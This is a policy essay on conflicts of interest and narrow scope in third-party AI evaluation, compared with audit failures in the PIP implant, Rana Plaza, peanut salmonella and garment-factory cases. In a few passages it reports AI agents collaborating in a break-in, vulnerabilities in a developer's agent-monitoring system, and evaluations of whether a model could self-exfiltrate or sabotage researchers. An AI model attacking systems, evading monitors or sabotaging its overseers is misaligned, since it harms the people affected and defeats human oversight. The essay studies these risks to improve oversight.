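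METR used to be less strict about donations. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. Half was a generous limit, since an evaluator that got 40% of its money from developers' staff could hardly have risked angering them, so the new rule is an improvement.

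Apollo Research charges the companies it works for. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says that it generally asks for market rates until the field develops something better. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The published norms mention no limit on how much of its income may come from one developer. Apollo therefore still has a conflict of interest because its clients pay it, although a fee is at least an amount that both sides could disclose.

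Vals AI is a commercial evaluator that builds benchmarks to measure how models perform on tasks in particular industries. CNBC reports that the company announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about thirty during the year. With that much capital, it could survive losing a customer, but its investors will eventually want a return, which has to come from customers.

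### Unreleased models and free computing

For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how those companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits this access and the breadth of the analysis with letting METR put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. An evaluator that lost such access could still test public models but would know much less about internal ones.

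A developer can make an evaluator's work worse without breaking off relations. It can offer fewer days, fewer models or slower replies, and outsiders would probably not notice. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the amount of access an evaluator gets shapes its entire method. For example, an evaluator who can read a model's reasoning can look there for signs of deception, while one who sees only the model's answers has to guess whether it is being deceptive.

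Evaluators also depend on the developer's staff being willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. Whichever account of the firings is right, such fear can deprive evaluators of useful sources through no fault of their own.

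Some safety groups depend less on developers. Buck writes that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" for Redwood Research. Much of Redwood's work does not require a developer's permission, which makes it freer to criticise developers. But a group that works without their permission will often have less information to base its criticism on.

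Evaluators also depend on developers, to a lesser extent, for free computing. Developers charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text, and METR discloses that they give it "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. According to NPR, METR acknowledged in one of its own reports that free computing and its work on non-public models both give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

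Evaluators could easily estimate the value of these gifts. The *Financial Transparency* page of MATS, a non-profit that does not evaluate developers, lists free access to OpenAI's products as a non-cash donation worth an estimated $120,000. If each evaluator published a similar annual figure, readers could compare the gift with the evaluator's budget. METR could probably buy most of its tokens with donated money now, but it would still depend on developers for access to models that aren't for sale.

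### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

METR and Redwood's investigation inside OpenAI in summer 2026 shows how these ties work when no fee is involved. On 28 July, METR published a list of questions that outsiders should be able to answer after an AI system misbehaves. The next day, it agreed with OpenAI to investigate the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

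OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones on METR's list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the agents' test had contributed to their behaviour. The question is sensible, though the answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI to the test. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation would cover.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. After their first visit, OpenAI twice invited them back to deal with gaps in the data behind their drafts, the last time on 15 and 16 August. By the end they had about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used to communicate, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They could not run the internal model that was mainly responsible, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

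OpenAI did not pay METR, but it gave the investigators free credits for running its models, of which they used roughly $400,000 worth, and let them run those models at unusually high speed. The credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the AI agents that did much of the analysis. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were also among the agents in the tests that led to the attack. The investigators therefore relied on OpenAI's own model to help judge the behaviour of OpenAI's models. An evaluator with its own computing resources could have used a competitor's model as a check, if OpenAI had let that model process its transcripts.

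In a footnote, METR admits that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The footnote is better evidence of the pressure than an outsider's suspicion would be. The motive was partly public-spirited, since the public also loses if developers stop letting investigators in, but a good motive does not make a softened sentence any more informative to the reader.

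METR's record since then suggests that criticism does not automatically end access. The August report disclosed that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI still chose METR for its embedded assessments in November. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was under heavy public pressure at the time and had reason to be seen working with its critics. A developer might behave differently under less pressure or with a less well-known evaluator.

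### Shares, jobs and other business

An evaluator's employees may have their own financial interests in a developer. For example, an engineer who leaves a developer for an evaluator may still hold $2 million of the developer's shares. If a damaging report delayed a product and the shares fell by 5%, she would lose $100,000. Apollo's norms remove anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of that organisation. This causes little disruption if a colleague can take over.

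However, Apollo's rule as worded would still let an employee with shares in Anthropic evaluate OpenAI, and that employee might profit if OpenAI did badly. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by requiring notified bodies to be independent of a provider's competitors as well as the provider. AI evaluators could adopt the same requirement, but it would exclude more people, because so many in the field have worked for one developer or another.

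Past jobs are a harder conflict of interest to deal with than shares, which can be sold. METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, headed by Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI. It became a separate organisation in 2023. Former employees know how a developer trains its models and where problems tend to be, but they may go easy on old friends, or be too harsh if they left after a quarrel.

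The prospect of a future job probably creates more pressure, because the developer decides whether to offer it. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, which reduces the temptation, but developers can also offer shares, which a non-profit does not have. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. California's new law includes one only for people who leave the developer.

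Some evaluators also do other business with the developer. Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty is supplying the staff who will work inside Anthropic, has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. The conflict is substantial because a serious finding about the safety of Anthropic's models would make them harder to sell, and another part of Accenture is trying to get companies to buy them. Accenture's executives have reason to think about this even if Faculty's evaluators never do.

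### Donors and social circles

AI safety researchers in San Francisco and London often know one another, and many share donors and offices. METR disclosed that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. It also disclosed that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR told NPR that it had recently adopted a conflict of interest policy, under which it balances the skills a project requires against potential bias.

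Donors can create a less direct tie between an evaluator and a developer. The dispute about Dustin Moskovitz and METR centres on a foundation's shares in Anthropic, which Forbes estimated at up to 0.8% of the company, according to Protos. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, a 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion. Critics say the money reaches METR partly through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. One critic replied that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to the sister of Anthropic's chief executive.

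These connections deserve disclosure, but they seem less worrying than dependence on access, because Anthropic could stop sharing models with METR tomorrow but cannot order a foundation to stop supporting METR. The stronger concern about donors is that there are so few of them. Epoch AI's *Funders* page shows that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies and measures AI progress, more than $22 million in October 2026 alone. If one funder supports much of a field, many organisations in that field have a reason not to offend the funder or anyone close to it.

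### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians to test AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI revealed in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation.

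Epoch AI had signed a contract that prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's funding of its math benchmark until OpenAI announced o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports what emerged in the 2025 dispute that followed. According to a forum post, the mathematicians had not known OpenAI was involved, and most had thought only Epoch AI would use their work. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced its score, and had made only a verbal promise not to train models on them.

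Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken its promise or that the score was wrong. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the result was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen. Holding back such problems was a much better safeguard than a promise, because a model trained on the leaked solutions would do noticeably worse on the held-back problems.

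The harm came from disclosing the funding late. Mathematicians who might have refused to work on an OpenAI project had no chance to do so, and readers in November assumed FrontierMath had no connection to the companies it would rank. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the funding from the start. A small organisation may find that difficult if the funder makes secrecy a condition of the money. But an evaluator can decide in advance to refuse any contract that hides who is paying, and cite that rule when a developer asks for secrecy.

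### The AEF-1 standard

Several evaluators have agreed on a rule of this kind, called AEF-1. It is a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, named after the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. METR contributed to the standard. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 answers questions about the conditions it worked under and its conflicts of interest, and readers can compare the answers with the standard's recommendations.

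SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, published one such disclosure about OpenAI's Astra model. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, so SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, but it then received only four. Readers of the disclosure can see that SecureBio had a fifth of the recommended time, which a bare statement that outside experts had tested the model would not have shown.

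But the standard did not get SecureBio the other sixteen days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If every evaluator refused to work in less than the recommended time, a developer that wanted to advertise an outside evaluation would have to allow that much time. If only one refuses, it may just lose its place to a less careful evaluator, and the model may get no biology testing at all. SecureBio therefore acted reasonably in doing what it could in four days and saying so, but developers have also learned from this that they can get an evaluation in four days.

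Conflicts of interest are harder to disclose usefully than working time. Someone who learns that METR shares a building with AI company staff cannot tell whether its report would otherwise have been harsher. SecureBio's own principles go beyond disclosure by ruling out funding that depends on its results and barring AI developers from controlling its research organisationally or financially. Such rules help readers more than a longer list of ties would, because they limit the evaluator's ties to developers as well as describing them.

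### Limits on income from one client

Accounting rules limit how much an audit firm can depend on one client for income, so that the firm can afford to lose any client. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, if a listed company provides more than 15% of its audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell those who oversee the company's accounts and consider having an outside accountant review the audit. After five years in a row, the firm must normally resign. British rules are stricter and generally bar a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of the firm's income.

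AI evaluators would find it hard to keep each client's share of their income within a 10% or 15% limit. An evaluator whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven of them to stay under 15%, and ten to reach 10%. There are only about six frontier developers, and even if all six hired the same evaluator, each would provide nearly 17% of its income. An evaluator that charges one developer $3 million a year would need a total income of $20 million to meet the 15% limit and $30 million to meet the 10% limit.

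If no single developer could provide more than 15% of an evaluator's income, three developers could together provide up to 45%. The evaluator could earn the rest by testing AI systems for banks and hospitals, for instance, or by taking grants and government contracts. Large accounting and consulting firms would meet the limit easily, but they are also the firms most likely to sell developers other products or services. A strict limit today could therefore push small specialists out and leave the work to companies with other conflicts of interest. A gentler version could give new evaluators a few years to meet the limit and require a second evaluator to review their reports until they do.

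A limit on income would also miss evaluators that depend on access. The $400,000 in credits that METR used at OpenAI was about 3% of METR's 2024 contributions and less than 1% of its recent commitments. METR would fall well under a limit based on either figure, yet OpenAI could have stopped the investigation on any of its six days. A more informative measure for such evaluators would be the share of their yearly reports that relied on access one developer could withdraw.

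### How strictly to separate evaluators from developers

The argument for strict separation is that nobody can measure bias in a particular report, while a flat ban is easy to check and leaves less room for excuses. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true third-party evaluation requires "true independence financially and otherwise". An evaluator that weighs skill against bias case by case, as METR does, is judging its own conflicts, usually while short of staff.

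The case against excluding evaluators who have worked for developers is that few people can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, expects that people with enough expertise will have had some contact with the companies during their careers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites an interview in which Barnes said METR has been struggling to hire enough researchers despite its new funding. A rule against anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude Barnes. The remaining evaluators might be independent but lack the expertise to tell when a model was deceiving them.

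The shortage justifies some ties much better than others. An evaluator loses no expertise when an employee sells her shares in the developer, so there is little excuse for letting her keep them while she works on the evaluation. There is also little excuse for an evaluator to sell the developer other services, since it can choose one job or the other, and firms other than Accenture could help Anthropic find customers, for example.

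Former employees are a different case because their experience at the developer makes them useful. Barring them from examining their old team for a year or two would remove the worst conflicts and keep most of the knowledge. Evaluators can also use mixed teams, in which someone with no ties to the developer leads the evaluation and writes its conclusions while a former employee advises on where to look. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia to fill gaps in expertise, and these arrangements could also help with independence.

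An evaluator's internal policies cannot end its dependence on access, because the developer controls that access. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A contract could achieve part of this sooner if the developer promised access to its next several models before the evaluator had reported on the first. The evaluator could then publish a harsh report on one model and still test the next.

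## How a narrow audit scope leaves the main risk unexamined

An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer and guaranteed access to its next three models could still miss the developer's worst problem if that problem falls outside the scope set in the audit contract. The parties usually agree on the scope before the auditor has seen any evidence, when they know least about where the problems are.

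### How scope is set and narrowed

The law sets the scope of some audits, such as those of listed companies' accounts, and customers set it for some audits of their suppliers. Otherwise the auditee and the auditor negotiate the scope, and the auditee has reason to keep it narrow because each extra day costs money and may uncover a problem. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields from organic food to nursing homes and found that nearly all had specific rules that help define the scope. AI developers and evaluators mostly set it in private contracts.

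An audit can be narrower than its readers suppose in several ways:

- It may cover one site, such as a head office but not the data centres.
- It may cover one product, such as a developer's best-known model but not the versions it adapts for particular customers.
- It may cover one risk, such as bias but not theft of the model.
- It may cover a short period, after which the company changes the product.
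- It may admit only some types of evidence, such as a model's answers but not its reasoning, or interviews with managers but not with engineers.
- It may check documents instead of the thing they describe. An auditor can confirm that a company has a good written procedure for testing without running a test, a weakness for which critics also faulted the privacy assessments of Facebook.

Most limits on an audit's scope are innocent, because no auditor can examine everything. They do harm when readers assume the audit covered more than it did, which can happen even if everything in the report is true. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under the American Civil Liberties Union's test method. Even a perfect score would not have addressed how Clearview obtained its photographs of people's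 faces, which was the subject of legal actions in California, Illinois and the European Union.

A scope can also omit a risk because nobody thought of it. The US government's standards institute regularly tested facial recognition software, but it did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. It then found that the software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify an Asian or African American person than a white man, as Raji and colleagues recount. For years, a vendor could have quoted a good official score that was accurate on average but badly misleading for many of the people its software would be used on.

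### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. To put the European CE mark on them, it needed approval from a notified body, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from the TÜV SÜD that certified the Brumadinho dam. According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system for designing, making and checking the implants, and reviewed their design file. Neither task required anyone to test an implant. TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times.

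From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with its own gel instead of the approved one in the design file, and it hid its gel when the auditors came. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that month. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. A court later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

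TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked raw materials by looking at purchase orders. From 2002, PIP ordered too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and in 2004, the year TÜV Rheinland certified the design, it ordered none. The auditors had the orders but did not compare them with production.

TÜV Rheinland argued that auditors work from samples and that PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier. Matching one gel to one product, it said, would have meant allowing for old stock and cancelled orders, which went beyond an ordinary audit. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted part of this defence in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But once evidence suggested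 that a device might break the rules, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

The French courts found that auditors had repeatedly recorded serious faults in how PIP sterilised implants and handled complaints, then played them down and recommended keeping the certificate. The auditors came from TÜV Rheinland's French sister company, which also managed the commercial relationship with PIP and set the notified body's fee. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held both companies liable. It decided that TÜV Rheinland should have made an unannounced visit by 1 September 2006, and that this would have uncovered the drums of unauthorised gel because staff would have had no time to hide them.

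In another group of cases, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021) awarded 13,456 women a provisional €3,000 each, about €40 million in all. It rejected the claims of 6,205 others who could not show that their implants were the certified model. The same court had found in 2015 that TÜV Rheinland was not at fault. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld liability from September 2006 and questioned why it should not start earlier, given the missing gel purchases in 2004. A companion ruling, the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023), partly overturned the Aix judgment, thirteen years after the inspectors found the gel.

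### The factories in Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, near Dhaka in Bangladesh, was built for shops and offices on a former pond. Its owners added floors without proper permission and let garment factories move in, although the structure could not bear the weight and vibration of their machinery. The building collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people.

One of the factories belonged to New Wave, which employed over 1,600 people there and made clothes for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. Loblaw required its suppliers to obey the law and keep a safe workplace, and it hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas to check. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025), drawing on the Ontario court's judgment, reports that Loblaw chose a "basic social audit", which covered working hours, pay, record-keeping, and health and safety rules. The factory paid $1,200 for it. For another $2,000, Bureau Veritas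 would have checked the building's construction and structural integrity, but Loblaw did not order this. Loblaw bought from 73 Bangladeshi factories between 2007 and 2013, so adding the structural check once at each would have cost about $146,000.

The danger of buildings collapsing was well known. A garment factory had collapsed in 2005, killing 65 people, and another building had collapsed in 2006, killing 22. In 2010, unions and campaigners asked buyers to press for a review of every multi-storey building that housed a garment factory.

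Bureau Veritas audited New Wave in 2011 and 2012 and reported 30 violations, including a missing factory licence, which it put in its second-highest risk category. The 2011 report included photographs of the illegal upper floors. Neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up. The auditors had photographed the main risk, but nobody was responsible for assessing whether the building would stand. After the collapse, Loblaw's chairman told shareholders that the company's audits "do not cover structural integrity" and that workers had faced an unacceptable risk.

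TÜV Rheinland had audited another factory in the building, Phantom Apparel, in June 2012. According to OECD Watch, which tracks complaints against multinational companies, survivors and campaign groups accused TÜV Rheinland of failing to report labour violations. This audit did not cover structural integrity either. But according to *More for show than safety*, published by ECCHR, one of the groups behind the complaint, the audit report described the quality of construction as good. If so, the remark was worse than saying nothing, because a buyer could easily mistake it for a finding.

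Survivors and bereaved relatives sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario for about C$2 billion. A judge dismissed the case in 2017 and ordered the plaintiffs to pay the companies more than C$2.3 million in costs. The appeal court agreed in 2018. Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* reports the court's reasoning that Bureau Veritas, the auditor, owed the workers no duty to examine the building's structure because it had never undertaken to do so. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in 2019. ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018) reports that a German government office that handles complaints against companies recommended talks on making audit reports more transparent and on whether factory owners should pay for audits.

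In the PIP cases, a notified body that saw warning signs had to look further, whatever its usual routine, whereas in Ontario the narrow contract protected the auditor. An auditor that expects to be judged as in Ontario is less exposed to liability if it agrees to examine less, and least exposed if it leaves out the risk most likely to kill someone.

### The Peanut Corporation of America

In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America sickened 714 people in 46 states and may have contributed to nine deaths, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, had a "superior" rating from AIB International, a food safety auditor the company had hired. Kellogg, which used the plant's peanut paste in crackers, had relied on AIB's audits.

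The March 2008 rating covered the general condition of the plant and its procedures. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the auditor's expertise was in fresh produce, that he did not know peanuts were prone to salmonella, and that the audit did not require him to test for it. Federal inspectors later obtained the company's records, which showed about a dozen positive tests for salmonella in 2007 and 2008.

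Documents released at a congressional hearing in March 2009 show that Nestlé, a potential buyer, sent its own staff to inspect the Blakely plant in 2002. They found that the plant lacked a proper plan for monitoring dangerous bacteria, and Nestlé did not buy from it. The plant may have changed in the six years between the two visits, so this is not a fair test of the two auditors. But Nestlé's staff asked about the hazard that mattered most to a company about to put the peanuts in its own products. In 2015 a federal judge sentenced the peanut company's chief executive to 28 years in prison for knowingly shipping contaminated food and deceiving customers about it.

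### What an AI certificate, a model test and a company-wide audit cover

AI developers can buy audits with much the same gaps. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns procedures, as did TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP's quality system. A model test before release examines the product itself, as a salmonella test would have done, but it covers only one version of the model.

| Type of audit | What the auditor examines | What it can easily miss |
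|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | Policies, records and whether staff follow them, within the part of the company that the certificate names | A dangerous model built in accordance with the procedures |
| Pre-release model test | What one model can do or tends to do under test conditions | Other models, later changes, security and how managers use the results |
| Company-wide audit | Models and the systems around them, computing hardware, and decision-making | Whatever the company hides or the auditor lacks time to sample |

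METR clearly stated the scope of its GPT-5 evaluation, published in August 2025. The evaluation covered only GPT-5, so its conclusions do not extend to other models OpenAI was training or using at the time. METR assessed whether the model could cause a catastrophe, which leaves out smaller harms such as bad medical advice. It considered three routes to catastrophe: the model might enormously speed up AI research, it might copy itself and keep running outside human control, or it might mislead researchers and sabotage their work. Biological weapons, criminals' use of the model for cyberattacks, and theft of the model were therefore outside the scope. The evidence METR listed was its own tests (mostly on software tasks), the model's written reasoning, and information from OpenAI about how it had developed the model. METR had little means of checking OpenAI's information for itself.

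METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by any of these routes. The conclusion was useful, and METR was open about its limits. But a later summary such as "independent experts found GPT-5 safe" leaves out all of those limits.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a whole AI developer from a sound finding about one part of it, and they describe four ways this can happen. An auditor may examine the safest model in a large portfolio and overlook a riskier one built for a partner. The developer may give a model a new tool or relax a filter after the auditor has tested it. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that works through many small steps. Finally, a developer may protect its public product well but leave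 its internal systems poorly protected. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without any of the safeguards an auditor tested.

### Why internal use belongs in scope

Testing a model before release suits harms that depend on wide use, such as bad medical advice reaching millions of people, but it can come too late for harms from internal use. Developers use their newest models internally for months, often with fewer restrictions and broader permissions than customers get. Brundage and colleagues add that an unannounced large training run or internal deployment could account for much of a company's risk, and that auditors would not know of it by default.

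The Hugging Face break-in came out of this kind of internal work. An auditor therefore needs a list of the models a developer is running, including those it does not sell, and a way to check that the list is complete. One way is to account for the developer's computing power. If a developer has enough chips for ten large projects and tells the auditor about seven, the auditor should ask what the remaining chips are used for.

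Audits should include internal models, even though developers fairly object that these models are their most valuable secrets and change from day to day. Those concerns justify restricting who sees the details and having auditors work on the company's premises. The full findings can go to the board or a regulator even if the public gets a summary.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose that each one state an AI Assurance Level from 1 to 4. Higher levels cover more of the company and rely less on trust. The dates and costs are their estimates from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

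| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What can still escape it | When feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Most of what the company says about itself | Abilities that only skilled testing brings out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
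| 3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Elaborate deception through compromised monitoring, collusion or hardware | Possibly early 2027 | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Very little | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million a year |

At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks, or at most a few months, testing one system through its API, with access to some internal documents. At level 2, the auditor spends months, repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff from several departments and checks that the model it tested is the one customers get. Level 3 is a commitment of several years. The auditor may examine anything, and someone other than the company must pay. Level 4 borrows from arms control. It uses tamper-evident records, inspections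 at short notice and several teams that share no tools or staff, and is meant to convince even a reader who assumes the company is trying to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. OpenAI's embedded assessments have some features of level 2, such as access to an internal model, but most of this work seems closer to level 1 because time and interviews were limited. The dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on large investments beginning soon after January 2026, and at the current pace early 2027 seems too optimistic for level 3.

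The levels show readers what an audit could not have detected, which no certificate in the three older industries did. But each level combines how long the auditor worked, how much it saw and how much of the company it covered into a single number, and people may remember the number and forget the rest. "Level 2" could become AI's version of "superior", especially if a developer earns it for one model and uses it to advertise all its products.

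### Remedies and what they cost

Legislators could fix a minimum scope so that developers cannot bargain it down. The Bangladesh Accord, a binding agreement that Loblaw and other buyers signed after the collapse, did something similar by making structural safety part of factory inspections. But legislators can also set the scope too narrowly. The European law that defined TÜV Rheinland's job at PIP did not require anyone to test an implant. Brundage and colleagues judge that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and omit harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Amending a law takes years, so it would be better for the law to name broad categories of risk and let a regulator update the details.

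Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors the right to widen their scope because important issues may emerge only during the work. Developers will worry about open-ended bills and about auditors examining trade secrets. A contract could limit the cost by setting aside a fifth of the budget, or $100,000 of a $500,000 audit, for whatever the auditor chooses to pursue.

Given the Ontario rulings, a right may not be enough. An auditor that volunteers to look at something new may become liable for missing a fault in it, and most AI evaluators are too small to survive a large lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues fear that liability could drive auditors away from the riskiest systems, where they are most needed. The rule from the PIP litigation seems a sensible model. An auditor need not examine everything, but it must follow up warning signs and is liable if it ignores them. Limiting damages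 for auditors who follow up honestly would make this rule easier to accept.

Unannounced checks would probably have exposed PIP, and they cost little compared with the harm it did. At an AI developer, an unannounced request for records would be more useful than an unannounced visit. An auditor could ask on a random day for the previous day's logs from a particular system, or compare the model customers are using with the one it tested. The company would have to keep its records ready for such requests, and it would reasonably want the auditor's staff cleared in advance. Random checks still cost far less than permanent monitoring, because the auditor checks only on some days while the company has to behave as though any day might be chosen.

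The easiest remedy is to state what the auditor did not examine. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list its exclusions with the reason for each, including refusal of access, and California will require registered auditors to state the limitations of their audits. Such a statement works only if the people who need it read it. Loblaw could have known from its own order that nobody was checking the building, but the workers on the upper floors had no way to know. A developer that advertises an audit should therefore have to print the main exclusions beside the result, in the same size of type.

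## Bribes, coached interviews and false records

Even an auditor with a broad scope gets most of its evidence from the company it is examining. Managers hand over the records, usually know the date of the visit and employ everyone the auditor interviews. A dishonest company can therefore deceive a conscientious auditor or try to bribe a less conscientious one. Social audits examine working conditions in factories and on farms, usually for the brands that buy from them. They provide examples of both deception and bribery, though far more of deception.

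### What happens in a social audit

A brand gives its suppliers a code of conduct on matters such as wages, working hours, child labour and fire safety. The brand or the supplier then hires a firm to check the factory against the code. The auditors meet the managers, walk through the building, read wage and attendance records, and interview some of the workers. Before they leave, they discuss their findings with the managers. They then write a report that lists what the factory should correct. If the factory wants a certificate, it normally has time to fix violations first. Certificates last six months to three years.

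Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws largely on interviews conducted between 2018 and 2022 with 20 current or former auditors, 23 representatives of clothing suppliers and brands, and 46 garment workers in Myanmar and India. Human Rights Watch also analysed 50 audit reports by six large firms, which a European brand had supplied on condition of anonymity. The interviewees were not a random sample, and auditors who disliked their industry may have been more willing to talk, so the study is good evidence of how deception works but not of how common it is.

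Many of the auditors complained that they had too little time. A standard audit lasts a day or a few days, and a former employee of a European fashion brand said that auditors would probably see only what the managers brought them. One veteran contrasted this with an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days and included off-site interviews and forensic work. It found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Clients rarely pay for that much work unless a scandal reaches the front pages or the United States threatens to ban imports.

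### How factories deceive auditors

A factory that knows when the auditors are coming can unlock its fire exits, clear the aisles and send under-age workers home, then reverse these changes the next day. Some audits are "semi-announced", meaning the factory knows the period in which the auditors will arrive but not the day. That makes staging harder, since the factory has to maintain the changes for the whole period.

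A factory may keep one set of wage books with the hours people really worked and a false set for auditors, with legal hours and legal pay. An auditor told Human Rights Watch that some suppliers in Pakistan hired consultants to organise double bookkeeping for retirement benefits and insurance. Another described a consulting industry, most widespread in China, that manipulates records and coaches workers before audits. To expose a well-made false wage book, an auditor needs a second record kept for another purpose, such as a production log showing that the sewing lines ran on a Sunday when the wage book records no one working.

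Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates labour abuses, looked into 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, and reported in 2021 that it had found falsified documents, workers coached to lie and attempts to hide workers who seemed to be there illegally. *Uncovering Audit Deception* (Broach, 2022), an article by one of its analysts, argues that deception has become more common as audits have. A supplier can also hide a whole site by sending orders to a workshop that the brand doesn't know about.

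Managers can also undermine interviews, which should otherwise solve these problems because workers know their own hours. Human Rights Watch found that managers in Cambodia, Bangladesh and India had coached workers before audits, and that some had warned them that they would lose their jobs if the result was bad. The warning is effective partly because it may be true. A brand that reads a bad report may take its orders elsewhere, which would also hurt the honest worker's colleagues. Workers can therefore have reason to stay silent even if nobody coaches them. One woman who was being sexually harassed at work said that she and others wanted it to stop but did not want their courage to put anyone out of work.

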